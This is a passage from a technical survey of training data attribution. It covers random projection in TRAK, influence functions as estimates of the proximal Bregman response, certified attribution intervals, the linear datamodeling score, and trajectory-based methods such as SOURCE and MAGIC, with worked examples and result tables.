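If gradient vectors have length one in these coordinates, the inner product of a vector with itself is 1, and the projection keeps about k/d of it. The inner product of two unrelated vectors is a sum of d products with random signs, each of size about 1/d, so its typical size is √d/d = 1/√d. Keeping k of these products reduces the typical size to √k/d, which multiplies it by only √(k/d). With d = 200 and k = 50, the score of a vector with itself falls from 1 to 0.25, while the typical size of the score between unrelated vectors falls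 from 0.071 to 0.035.

For related examples to stay ahead, (k/d)‖β‖² has to be much larger than √(k/d)‖β‖. This gives the condition of Tong and colleagues on the projection dimension:

k ≫ d/‖β‖².

Because ‖β‖² is roughly d under these assumptions, the right-hand side is small. Related scores exceed unrelated ones by a factor of about √d before projection and √k after it. The separation after projection therefore depends on the number of dimensions kept, not the fraction of dimensions kept. Projecting to 20 dimensions leaves a factor of about 4.5, and projecting to 20,000 leaves about 141.

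The fraction k/d affects how well projection preserves the order of the unrelated examples. In the same idealised picture, their projected scores have a correlation of √(k/d) with their unprojected scores. With ten million weights and k = 20,000, that is about 0.04, so the order would be almost entirely noise. Real gradients vary mostly along far fewer directions than there are weights, so projection should disturb the order less.

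Most useful training examples lie between the two extremes. Tong and colleagues sketch an argument that if the inputs of two examples have correlation α, both the influence and its errors scale by about α. After projection, such an example stands out only if α is well above 1/√k, which is about 0.03 for k = 1,000.

Averaging over M models with independent projections relaxes the condition to Mk ≫ d/‖β‖², if one averages the finished scores. TRAK instead averages two factors separately and multiplies the averages, which leaves out the covariance between the factors. The resulting bias remains as M grows. According to Tong and colleagues, this bias can change the sizes of the scores but not the difference in order of magnitude between related and unrelated examples.

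### The simulated separation

The three-class simulation had 100 input features and d = 200 parameters. The last column of the table is the 5% quantile of the related scores divided by the 95% quantile of the unrelated ones, both in absolute value.

| Quantity | Related, 5% quantile | Unrelated, 95% quantile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True influence | 0.111 | 0.067 | 1.66 |
| After linearisation | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
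| With the one-step formula | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| Projected, k = 3d/4 | 0.135 | 0.096 | 1.42 |
| Projected, k = d/2 | 0.081 | 0.073 | 1.11 |
| Projected, k = d/4 | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.89 |
| Projected, k = d/10 | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.42 |

A ratio above one means that at least 95% of the related scores are larger than 95% of the unrelated ones. Below one, the weakest related examples score lower than the strongest unrelated ones, so no threshold separates the groups cleanly. Even a ratio above one does not guarantee that the related example ranks first. In a training set of 50,000 unrelated examples, the top 5%, or 2,500 examples, could all outrank it.

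The simulation also shows how strict the condition on k is. Since ‖β‖² was 100, the threshold d/‖β‖² was just 2. At k = 20, ten times the threshold, the ratio was already down to 0.42. The related and unrelated scores still differed in typical size, with the 95% quantile of the related scores 3.9 times that of the unrelated ones.

Tong and colleagues also tested the rankings on CIFAR-10. They reduced each image to 200 random features and trained a logistic regression with 1,800 parameters, which reached only 38.7% test accuracy. For each of 100 test images, they ranked 100 training images by true and by approximate influence.

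| Scores | Same top image | Overlap of the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Linearised | 74 of 100 | 77% |
| Projected, k = 1,350 | 68 of 100 | 58% |
| Projected, k = 900 | 44 of 100 | 47% |
| Projected, k = 450 | 26 of 100 | 34% |

By chance, the top image would match once in 100 and the top tens would overlap by 10%. The scores are therefore informative, but their exact order is unreliable. Even without projection, the first five images matched in the right order for only 6 of the 100 test images. These pairs belong to the unrelated case, where the theory predicts the largest errors in the ranking.

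### More parameters than examples

The main theorems require fewer parameters than examples, but most networks in attribution studies have many more parameters than examples. Tong and colleagues also check their assumptions for networks with one hidden layer, but this requires the number of examples, n, to be larger than d and much larger than the square of the number of hidden neurons. With 1,000 hidden neurons, that means far more than a million examples.

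For d greater than n, Tong and colleagues outline a version with a ridge penalty, which makes the matrix H invertible. They expect the factors k/d and √(k/d) to carry over if H is also well conditioned, but they do not prove a full set of theorems for this case.

Good conditioning is hard to obtain at the final parameters. With more parameters than examples, some directions get all their curvature from the penalty, so the penalty would have to be comparable to the largest eigenvalue of the data term. Otherwise, the proof of the projection result gives only loose bounds on how much the related score shrinks. If κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue, the score is multiplied by a factor between roughly (1/κ)(k/d) and κ(k/d), and never by more than one. For κ = 100,000 and k/d = 0.1, the factor could be anywhere from about one millionth to one.

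The theorems also require the loss to have a minimum curvature at every training example. A network that is nearly certain about its training labels violates this assumption too, because the curvature p(1 − p) is then close to zero. The theorems therefore suggest where errors arise in deep networks but do not bound them.

### From retraining to an influence estimate

Tong and colleagues assume that training reaches a minimum and that retraining without one example reaches another minimum nearby, but ordinary training guarantees neither. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae and colleagues measured how much it matters when such assumptions fail. They started with actual retraining and changed one thing at a time until they reached the influence estimate.

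| Source of difference | What changes at this step |
|---|---|
| Warm start | Retraining begins at the trained weights, not at the original random ones |
| Proximity | A penalty keeps the weights near θ* |
| Unfinished training | A penalty on changing the training outputs replaces the training loss |
| Linearisation | First-order outputs and a quadratic loss replace the exact ones |
| Solver error | A fast approximate algorithm replaces the exact matrix inverse |

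The warm start matters because a large network has many minima, and where training ends depends on the initial parameters. The proximity penalty comes from damping, since adding λI to the matrix has the same effect as penalising the squared distance from θ*.

The earlier model f(x; w) = w + w²x, with targets 1 and 3 at x = 0, shows the effect of unfinished training. Suppose training stops early at w = 1.5, where f(1) = 3.75. Deleting the example with target 3 and continuing to train lowers w to 1 and f(1) to 2, a drop of 1.75. But continuing with both examples would have raised f(1) to 6, so the deletion lowers f(1) by 4 at the end of training. The drop of 1.75 combines the effect of the deletion with the effect of longer training.

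Replacing the training loss removes this second effect. The new objective penalises changes to the outputs at w = 1.5 and subtracts the loss on the deleted example:

(w − 1.5)² − ½(w − 3)².

Its minimum is at w = 0, where f(1) = 0, so the drop is 3.75. The first-order influence score at w = 1.5 is 4 × ½ × 1.5 = 3, which is much closer to 3.75 than to 1.75. This is the adjustment problem described in the previous section, without the proximity penalty. Bae and colleagues call the solution of the full problem the proximal Bregman response function, and argue that influence functions actually estimate it.

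### How large the differences are

For each task, Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training examples one at a time and compared the outputs on the training set at every step. In logistic regression with a weight penalty, all five differences were small. In the neural networks, the first three dominated, and the last two were usually at least ten times smaller. For a small language model trained for only 10 epochs, unfinished training contributed the most.

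For networks trained on MNIST, they also correlated the influence estimates with the changes in test loss from three ways of removing an example. The first three columns give Pearson correlations.

| Network | Retraining from the start | Retraining from θ* | Proximal Bregman response | Rank correlation with the Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
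| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

With 20 deletions, correlations between about −0.44 and 0.44 are compatible with no relationship, so most of the values for retraining are indistinguishable from zero. The estimates may still be useful, because one deletion has a tiny effect that random variation between training runs can easily hide.

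The high correlations in the last two columns are partly expected, because Bae and colleagues designed the objective so that its first-order solution is the influence estimate. The correlations still show that linearisation and the solver cause little further error when a single example is deleted. But the rank correlation for LeNet is only 0.52, so this agreement does not always extend to the order of the examples.

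Bae and colleagues found a small linearisation error, while Tong and colleagues allow one as large as the influence. These results are compatible because the two groups use the term differently. Tong and colleagues count the omission of the network's own curvature, Σ ℓ'ᵢ ∇²f, as linearisation error. Bae and colleagues drop that term one step earlier in their sequence, when they replace the training loss with the penalty on the outputs. Its omission is therefore part of the difference that they attribute to unfinished training, even if training has finished.

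In further experiments with a fully connected network on a tenth of MNIST, wider layers reduced the linearisation error, longer training reduced the difference due to unfinished training, and weight decay reduced all five parts. Stronger damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but increased the proximity difference, so the estimate became more accurate for a quantity that was further from the result of retraining. Removing more examples sharply increased the linearisation error, which matters for TRAK because its evaluations leave out large parts of the training set.

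### Which question the estimate answers

Bae and colleagues argue that the proximal Bregman response is enough for finding influential or mislabelled examples. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* uses the same target for language models. *Steering by Influence* (2026) also relies on it in a method for adjusting a model's activations. According to the paper, the curvature correction favours influence specific to a concept over directions that disturb the model broadly.

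The Bregman response is not enough to determine what a model would have learned had a document never been in its training data, because a model trained from scratch without that document could learn the same thing from others. Averaging over independently trained networks, as TRAK does, makes attribution depend less on any one minimum, but each network's score still describes a small change around its own θ*.

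### Guarantees for a linearised model

If small changes to the training data reorder the attribution scores, the scores are a poor basis for decisions. Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, try to compute intervals that contain a score for every dataset within a given Wasserstein distance of the real one. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance the data points must move to turn one dataset into the other.

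For a convex loss with a unique minimum, the trained weights vary smoothly with the data, so such an interval can describe actual retraining. For a neural network, a small change to the data may send training to a different minimum, and no derivative at θ* can predict the jump. Li and colleagues therefore turn to the linearised model, whose score is

φ(z)ᵀ Q⁻¹ φ(zᵢ),

where Q is the average of φφᵀ over the training set plus a small multiple of the identity. This version omits the factor for the example's remaining error. With the gradient features held fixed, the score has one well-defined value for any dataset and varies smoothly with it, so one can bound its change.

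The bound is easiest to derive in the coordinates ψ = Q^(−1/2) φ, where the score is just ψ(z) · ψ(zᵢ). Giving a little more weight to a data point u changes Q, and the score then changes at the rate

−(ψ(z) · ψ(u)) (ψ(u) · ψ(zᵢ)),

plus a term that does not depend on u. If every ψ(u) has a length of at most R, moving u by a distance δ in these coordinates changes the rate by at most 2 ‖ψ(z)‖ ‖ψ(zᵢ)‖ R δ. Writing L for this expression without δ, the interval for datasets within distance ε is the score plus or minus εL, apart from terms of order ε².

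### Small eigenvalues and the choice of distance

Measured in ordinary Euclidean distance, the same score is far more sensitive. If λⱼ and eⱼ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of Q, then

φ(z)ᵀ Q⁻¹ φ(zᵢ) = Σⱼ (1/λⱼ) (φ(z) · eⱼ) (φ(zᵢ) · eⱼ).

An error in φ(zᵢ) along eⱼ is multiplied by 1/λⱼ. Suppose Q has eigenvalues 1 and 0.0001, and the test example has typical components of 1 and 0.01 along the two eigenvectors. Moving φ(zᵢ) by 0.01 along the first eigenvector changes the score by 0.01. The same move along the second changes it by 0.01 × 0.01/0.0001 = 1, a hundred times as much. Li and colleagues call this spectral amplification.

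On a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, the largest eigenvalue of Q was 271,000 times the smallest. The theorems of Tong and colleagues assume that this kind of ratio stays bounded. The sensitivity constant L was about 77 million in Euclidean distance and about 1 million in the ψ coordinates, a reduction by a factor of 76. Li and colleagues count a ranking as certified if the intervals of the two scores do not overlap. By this criterion, 68.7% of the rankings were certified with distance in the ψ coordinates and none with Euclidean distance.

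The scores are the same in both cases, but the guarantee covers a different set of changes. In the example with two eigenvalues, the move along the second eigenvector has a Euclidean length of 0.01 but a length of 1 in the ψ coordinates, so a radius of 0.01 in the new distance excludes the move that caused the problem. This exclusion is reasonable if real datasets rarely differ along such directions, but that needs separate evidence. The figure of 68.7% does not show that the scores withstand the changes for which the Euclidean version failed.

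The guarantee is also weaker than "certified" suggests, for two reasons. The intervals ignore terms of order ε², and Li and colleagues cap ‖ψ(z)‖² for test examples far from the training data so that extreme cases do not dominate. The cap makes the intervals narrower than the derivation allows for the examples whose scores are least stable, although Li and colleagues describe it as conservative.

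The quantity ‖ψ(zᵢ)‖², a form of leverage, is useful even without the intervals. After corrupting 10% of the training labels, Li and colleagues found 94.1% of the corrupted examples in the 20% of the data with the highest leverage. This result supports using leverage to clean data, but it doesn't test whether the intervals are correct.

### From the surrogate to the network

A guarantee about the surrogate carries over to the network only if one can also bound the difference between them. The certificate keeps the gradient features fixed when the data changes, whereas retraining would change them. The certified interval can therefore miss the retrained network's score, as it does for the model w + w²x, trained to w = 2 on targets 1 and 3 at x = 0. The gradient features are 1 at both training inputs and 5 at x = 1, so Q = 1 (without the added identity term) and the score is 5. Changing the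 target 3 to 1 leaves the training features as they were, so the distance between the two datasets is zero and the certified interval contains only 5. But retraining takes w to 1, where the feature at x = 1 is 3, and the new score is 3.

If the surrogate's estimate differs from the network's true influence by at most e, we can widen each interval by e on both sides, and any ranking that still holds after the widening also holds for the network. The linearisation theorem of Tong and colleagues gives such a bound for models with fewer parameters than examples. Their e can be as large as the influence itself, so the bound can separate strong influences from weak ones but can't order examples of similar strength. No comparable bound is available for deep networks with more parameters than examples.

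The CIFAR-10 experiment of Li and colleagues avoids most of this difficulty because they trained only the 5,130 parameters in the last layer of a pretrained network. The loss is convex in those parameters, and the layer's input activations never change. Retraining this layer on altered data would take little compute and would show directly how many certified rankings retraining confirms. However, their reported retraining test used a two-layer network on MNIST. Removing the highest-ranked training examples raised the test loss 2.1 times faster than removing random ones, so the scores are useful for finding examples that matter, but the test did not check any interval.

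## Retraining experiments on attribution

The proofs do not cover the deep networks on which people want to use attribution, so the main evidence comes from experiments that remove training data, retrain the network and compare the new outputs with the predicted ones.

### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues introduced the standard measure, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), together with TRAK. One draws many random, equal-sized subsets of the training set and trains a network on each. The attribution method predicts each network's output on a given test example by adding up the scores of the training examples in its subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the actual outputs, averaged over many test examples.

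Suppose that a training set has four examples with scores A = 0.5, B = 0.2, C = 0.1 and D = −0.3. Networks trained on the six possible pairs give these outputs:

| Subset | Sum of scores | Output after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| A, C | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| B, C | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| A, D | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| B, D | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| C, D | −0.2 | 0.6 |

The sums put the top two rows in the wrong order, and also the next two, so the LDS is 0.89. A perfect ranking would give 1, and unrelated scores would give about 0.

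The LDS depends only on the order of the sums, so the scale of the scores doesn't affect it. Adding 1 to every score makes D's score positive but leaves the LDS at 0.89, because every subset has two examples and so every sum rises by 2. A high LDS is therefore no evidence that the scores have the right size, or even the right sign.

The LDS also treats effects as additive. For example, a prediction might be 1 if the network has trained on at least one of two identical examples and 0 otherwise. Among random halves of a large dataset, about a quarter contain neither copy, half contain one and a quarter contain both. The best additive scores reach an LDS of only 0.82, because they give the copies equal weight and so predict a higher output for two copies than for one, although the actual outputs are equal.

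The result also depends on the fraction of data kept. If each subset keeps 99% of the data, about 98% of the subsets contain both copies, and the pair's effect hardly ever shows. Park and colleagues computed TRAK scores using subsets with half the data, then tested them against networks trained on three quarters of it. The scores still predicted the networks' outputs, though somewhat less well.

Random variation between training runs also lowers the LDS, so a low LDS can occur even when the attribution scores are good. Suppose changing the random seed causes four times as much variance in the output as changing the training subset. Even perfect predictions of the expected output would then correlate at about 0.45 with the outputs of single networks, and at about 0.75 with averages over five networks.

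### TRAK against earlier methods

Park and colleagues drew 100 random halves of each training set, trained five networks on each half and averaged their outputs. They used 2,000 test examples for each task. The networks were ResNet-9s trained on CIFAR-10 and on only its cat and dog images, ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, and BERT models fine-tuned on QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question.

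They compared TRAK with datamodels and TracIn, among other methods. Datamodels, from Ilyas and colleagues, are linear regressions on the outputs of retrained networks. They are fitted directly to what the LDS measures, so with enough networks they should come close to the best possible additive scores. TracIn, published by Pruthi and colleagues in 2020, uses several checkpoints saved during training. At each one, it multiplies the inner product of the test and training examples' loss gradients by the learning rate, then it sums the results. This sum is a coarse version of the path kernel, with no inverse matrix.

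The table gives the LDS, with the number of trained networks behind the scores in brackets.

| Task | TRAK | Datamodels | Influence functions | TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 0.203 (5) | 0.162 (1,000) | not reported | 0.056 (100) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.271 (20) | 0.199 (5,000) | 0.037 (1) | 0.056 (20) |
| QNLI | 0.416 (10) | 0.344 (20,000) | 0.114 (1) | 0.077 (1) |
| ImageNet | 0.188 (100) | 0.145 (30,000) | 0.037 (20) | 0.008 (1) |

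On CIFAR-10, TRAK took 20 minutes on one GPU, TracIn took 60 minutes, datamodels 2,500 and influence functions 20,000. On ImageNet, TRAK took about two days and datamodels about a year. Datamodels can become more accurate than TRAK when they are fitted to more networks, and Park and colleagues used up to 300,000 for CIFAR-10. The table therefore shows that TRAK needs far less computing time to reach a given accuracy, but not that it is the more accurate method.

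Scores for individual examples agree with datamodel scores much less than one might expect from the LDS values. Among training examples to which datamodels gave a nonzero weight on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between TRAK and datamodel scores was only 0.26, even with 100 networks. The correlation with datamodel scores was 0.03 for influence functions and 0.00 for TracIn. The LDS uses sums over thousands of examples, so errors in individual scores can average out.

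The influence functions were also at a disadvantage, because Park and colleagues computed them only for the last layer. Using more layers made the calculation diverge or run out of memory. When they restricted TRAK to the last layer, its LDS fell from 0.413 to 0.120 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.589 to 0.195 on QNLI, so much of TRAK's lead comes from using every layer. The drop also shows that the full after kernel is much better for attribution than the conjugate kernel, although Long found that the two usually gave SVMs of similar accuracy.

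The inverse matrix matters even more. Removing it from the TRAK formula cut the LDS on cats and dogs from 0.499 to 0.056, the same as TracIn's on that task. Without a correction for directions that many examples share, gradient similarity predicts the effects of retraining poorly.

### The benefit of averaging

With a single network, TRAK's LDS on cats and dogs was 0.096, less than half its LDS with five networks. This was still higher than the LDS of any other gradient-based method that Park and colleagues tested.

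Averaging the networks' errors separately from the rest of the formula gave an LDS of 0.499, compared with 0.416 for averaging the finished scores. The bias that Tong and colleagues found in separate averages evidently does little harm to the ranking here.

Much of the benefit of averaging over more networks remains when they come from only a few training runs. On CIFAR-10, 100 checkpoints from 100 independent runs gave an LDS of 0.355, and 100 checkpoints from only five runs gave 0.329. Some of this benefit may come from averaging out the noise of the random projections. Consistent with this, the LDS rose and then fell as the projection dimension grew, and the best dimension was larger when there were more networks to average. Park and colleagues suggest that a small projection also acts as regularisation.

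The networks also do not need to finish training. In another comparison on CIFAR-10, the LDS was 0.100 for networks trained for one epoch, 0.204 for five epochs and 0.308 for the full 25. Networks thus reached two thirds of the final LDS after a fifth of the training, which fits the finding that the kernel improves fastest in the first epochs.

### Removing the highest-scoring examples

Another experiment is to remove the training examples that a method ranks highest for a given prediction, rather than a random subset, then retrain and measure how much the prediction changes. This tests the top of the ranking, which is what most users of attribution look at.

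Park and colleagues ran a retraining experiment with CLIP, a type of model that places images and captions in a common space so that matching pairs lie close together. They chose 100 pairs of images and captions, removed the top-ranked training examples for each pair and retrained ten times. Removing 400 examples, less than 0.5% of the training set, lowered the similarity between image and caption by 0.36 of the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of similarity in the dataset. Removing the 400 nearest neighbours in CLIP's own space lowered it by 0.11 of that gap, so the most influential examples are evidently not just the most similar ones. Removing the examples chosen by TracIn had no significant effect.

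On CIFAR-10, TRAK with 100 networks was about as good as datamodels with 50,000 networks at finding sets of training images whose removal would make a retrained network misclassify a given test image.

### Following the training run

TRAK and influence functions use only the weights at the end. A different family of methods traces what happened to each example's contribution during training. SGD-influence, which Hara and colleagues proposed in 2019, is the basic version. An example used at step t moves the weights by −η∇ℓᵢ, and every later step changes this displacement slightly. To first order, the effect on the final output is

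−η ∇f(z; θ_T)ᵀ (I − ηH_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − ηH_{t+1}) ∇ℓᵢ(θ_t),

where H_s is the Hessian of the loss on the batch at step s. Each factor shrinks the displacement in directions of high curvature and leaves it almost unchanged in flat ones.

In the earlier run of the model f(x; w) = w + w²x, with one step on label 1 and then one on label 3 at a learning rate of 0.5, the weight went from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1.75. Without the label-1 example it would have ended at 1.5, so that example raised the output at x = 0 by 0.25. SGD-influence also gives 0.25, because the example's step adds 0.5 to the weight and the next step halves that difference. The first-order score at the final weight is ½ × (1 − 1.75) = −0.375. Its sign is wrong because it uses the error at the end of training, when the output is above 1, although the output was below 1 when the model trained on the example.

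SGD-influence is itself a linear approximation. At x = 1 it predicts an effect of 4.5 × 0.25 = 1.125, while the true effect is 1.0625.

The practical difficulty is memory, since the exact calculation needs the weights at every step. According to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, the largest model on which anyone had done it as of 2024 had 300,000 parameters. Data value embedding (DVEmb; Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the work by approximating each Hessian by the outer products of the examples' gradients, as described in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026). A single backward pass over the training record then gives each example a vector for the step that used it. The score is the inner product of this vector with a test example's gradient, so the same pass works for every test example.

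### SOURCE

Bae, Lin and colleagues designed SOURCE as a compromise that needs only a few checkpoints. It divides the run into segments and assumes that within each one the learning rate, the average gradient and the average Hessian stay the same. The effect of the K steps in a segment then has a closed form. Along a direction with curvature σ, an example's average gradient is multiplied by

(1 − exp(−ηKσ)) / σ,

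where an influence function would use 1/σ. With η = 0.1 and K = 100, the two agree at σ = 1, where both factors are about 1. At σ = 0.001, the influence function multiplies the gradient by 1,000 and SOURCE by only 9.95, because 100 steps are too few for the weights to move far along such a flat direction. Each later segment then multiplies the displacement by exp(−ηKσ). For a segment of the same length, this factor is about 0.00005 at σ = 1 and 0.99 at σ = 0.001, so later training erases almost everything in the steep direction and almost nothing in the flat one.

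SOURCE estimates how much of a training example's contribution survived to the end of training, using gradients from the stage when the network saw the example. The after kernel cannot provide this information because it is computed only from the final parameters. With a single segment, the SOURCE formula behaves much like an influence function with damping 1/(ηK). The damping therefore represents the limited length of training, in addition to being numerically convenient.

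Bae, Lin and colleagues compared SOURCE with TRAK, TracIn and influence functions on regression, image, text and language-modelling tasks. Their influence functions used EK-FAC, a structured approximation to the Gauss-Newton matrix that makes it practical to include more than the last layer, so this was a stronger baseline than the one Park and colleagues used. They plotted the LDS values but did not list them. SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task when each method had checkpoints from one training run, and on every task except CIFAR-10 when each had ten runs. They left TRAK out of the comparison on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, because it had no public implementation for language modelling.

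SOURCE's advantage was clearest in two situations that break the assumptions of methods based on the final weights. In the first, training stopped after three epochs on data with corrupted labels. Influence functions did worse than TracIn here, although they had done better on fully trained networks. In the second, the network was trained on one dataset and then on another, for instance on digits rotated by different angles, and the methods had to estimate how the first dataset affected the final predictions. TRAK and influence functions had to treat the two datasets as one. In both situations, SOURCE with a single run usually beat the other methods with ten.

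When Bae, Lin and colleagues removed just one training example, random variation between runs again hid the effect, even after averaging, and the correlation dropped sharply for every method, including SOURCE.

SOURCE takes as much compute as running an EK-FAC influence function once per checkpoint, and most of these experiments used six checkpoints. The extra compute seems worthwhile where training was short or had several stages, but less clearly so for networks trained close to convergence on one dataset.

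### MAGIC

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) removed most of the remaining approximations. It multiplies the loss of each training example by its own weight, normally 1, so that the trained network's output is a function of these n weights. It then computes the exact derivative of the output with respect to each weight and predicts the effect of deleting a group of examples by adding up their derivatives.

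The algorithm works backwards from the final output through all T training steps, calculating how each example in the batch affected the result. The derivative therefore accounts for the order of the batches and for the momentum and rescaling of optimisers like Adam. It also accounts for feature learning, because an example seen early changes the network's weights and so the gradients of all later examples, whereas the after kernel holds every gradient fixed at its final value. The algorithm saves only about log T training states and recomputes the others as needed. MAGIC's only approximation is that the output changes linearly with the weights given to the training examples.

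The evaluation also differs in that Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the starting weights and the batch order, so retraining shows how one particular network would have turned out with less data. On CIFAR-10 with a random 1% of the data removed, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. It also predicted the size of the loss, while the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC were of the wrong order of magnitude. MAGIC became less accurate as the removed share rose to 20%, as one would expect of a linear prediction.

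Part of this gap arises because TRAK tries to predict the average over random seeds, which cannot capture how a single run reacts to losing a particular set of images. The gap is still informative for explaining an individual network. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging MAGIC's predictions over seeds would also predict the average that TRAK targets.

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each test example, and each pass takes three to five times as much computation as training the network. For one CIFAR-10 test image, this takes about 15 minutes, far less than TRAK or EK-FAC would take. For all 10,000 test images, it would take over 100 days, whereas the running time of the other methods hardly grows. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) addresses this problem by trying to recover the derivatives for many test examples together.

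MAGIC also requires the output to depend smoothly on the weights given to the data, and with many standard training recipes it does not. One can often change the recipe to make training smooth, but this takes work. A simpler remedy is to treat the network after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but MAGIC then cannot attribute anything to the data used in those first steps, when the kernel changes fastest.

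### Errors from following the run

A method that follows training can make errors that a method based on the final weights cannot. Deng and colleagues sort the errors by origin. Configuration errors arise when the formula describes a different training procedure from the one used, most often because it assumes plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) when the network was trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. Algorithmic errors come from approximations such as the first-order expansion. System errors, which were small, come from rounding and from hardware that does not repeat calculations exactly.

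Deng and colleagues extended SGD-influence to AdamW and tested both versions. To measure the true effects, they retrained with an example left out of a single step. The table gives rank correlations between the estimated and true effects at the highest and lowest learning rates they tried.

| Network and data | Learning rate | Formula for SGD | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
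| Fully connected, MNIST | 10⁻⁵ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 10⁻⁵ | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Using the right optimiser in the formula helped in every case. But at a learning rate of 10⁻³, Adam's usual default, even the corrected formula's predictions had almost no relation to the true effects in the convolutional network. Larger steps take the weights further from the point where the linear approximation holds. A lower learning rate also changes the network less, so the high correlations in the table partly reflect an easier problem.

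The number of remaining steps matters for the same reason, since each one adds a small error and these errors accumulate. The AdamW formula ranked the members of a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates for examples used in the last few steps, but much less reliably for examples used early. The kernel also changes most early in training, so these methods are weakest in the part of the run that the after kernel leaves out.

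Deng and colleagues derived a way to estimate each example's error without retraining. In the MNIST networks, the estimate had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error, so one could at least use it to discard the most unreliable scores.

These results seem to conflict with MAGIC's near-perfect LDS, since both methods are linear approximations that follow the whole run. Several differences probably contribute. MAGIC was tested on removing hundreds of examples together, so errors in single scores could cancel, while Deng and colleagues removed one example from one step. MAGIC also uses exact derivatives and training recipes chosen to be smooth. The AdamW formula builds on the efficient version of SGD-influence, and Deng and colleagues' measure of first-order expansion error would include any error from its approximate Hessians. They left an analysis of MAGIC to future work. They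 also did not test TRAK, so the low correlations are not evidence that the after kernel would have done better.

### Scores from a different network

Attribution scores computed on one network can predict the results of retraining another. Zhang, Deng and colleagues studied outsiders who know the training data but cannot obtain the trained model (*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, 2025). They computed TRAK scores on a substitute network trained on the same data, then measured the LDS against the target network retrained on each of 50 subsets of that data.

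| Target | Network that supplied the scores | Size relative to target | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | Same architecture | 1.00 | 0.324 |
| ResNet-9 | TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.212 |
| ResNet-9 | Plain convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.137 |
| ResNet-9 | ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.099 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | Same architecture | 1.00 | 0.458 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | 3 layers | 0.52 | 0.448 |
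| Music Transformer, 6 layers | 9 layers | 1.49 | 0.287 |
| GPT-2 | Same architecture | 1.00 | 0.169 |
| GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.165 |
| GPT-2 | Small GPT-2 for children's stories | 0.03 | 0.104 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a substitute works if it has a similar architecture, even if it is much smaller. The table broadly supports this, with exceptions such as ResNet-18, which scored worse than a plain convolutional network despite being more similar to ResNet-9. Training the substitute to imitate the target's outputs made little difference, so two networks can agree more closely on predictions without agreeing more closely on attributions. Surrogates may have the same problem, since people usually judge them by how well they match the network's outputs.

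Even networks with random weights gave TRAK scores with an LDS clearly above zero on small image tasks. For GPT-2 on WikiText-2, the pretrained weights gave an LDS of 0.182 and the fine-tuned weights 0.161. The difference is small, but fine-tuning did not improve the scores. If fine-tuning stays close to the linear regime, as it did on many of the tasks that Malladi and colleagues studied, the kernel should be similar before and after.

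A method can therefore have a good LDS even if its scores contain no information about the particular θ* under study. LDS measures how well the method predicts the results of training an architecture with a given procedure on different data. Zhang and colleagues consider LDS a poor fit for methods like SGD-influence, which explain one run, and call for a measure suited to individual networks. MAGIC's fixed-seed test is one such measure.

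### Tests on language models

Many evaluations of attribution in language models check whether the top-ranked documents look right, for example because they state the relevant fact. This takes much less compute than retraining, but an experiment by Park and colleagues shows how misleading it can be. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters, on short abstracts that state facts, and asked which abstracts had taught the model each fact. The benchmark, FTRACE-TREX, counts an abstract as correct if it expresses the fact. A method's score is the average of one divided by the rank of the first correct abstract, so a method that always ranks a correct abstract first would score 1.

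TRAK had a retrieval score of 0.42 and TracIn 0.09. BM25, a standard search formula that compares words and does not use the model, scored 0.77. Park and colleagues then removed abstracts and fine-tuned again, for 50 facts and eight models. Removing the abstracts TRAK chose lowered accuracy by 34%, while removing those BM25 chose lowered it by 10%. Removing the abstracts that the benchmark lists as correct lowered it by only 12%. The model could apparently learn many facts without any abstract that stated them, perhaps by combining other facts or from the form of similar sentences. For example, a model that has read that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian may guess that a person from Korea is Korean. Retrieval scores therefore measure whether a method finds text that supports an answer. Such text is useful for checking the answer but does not show where the answer came from.

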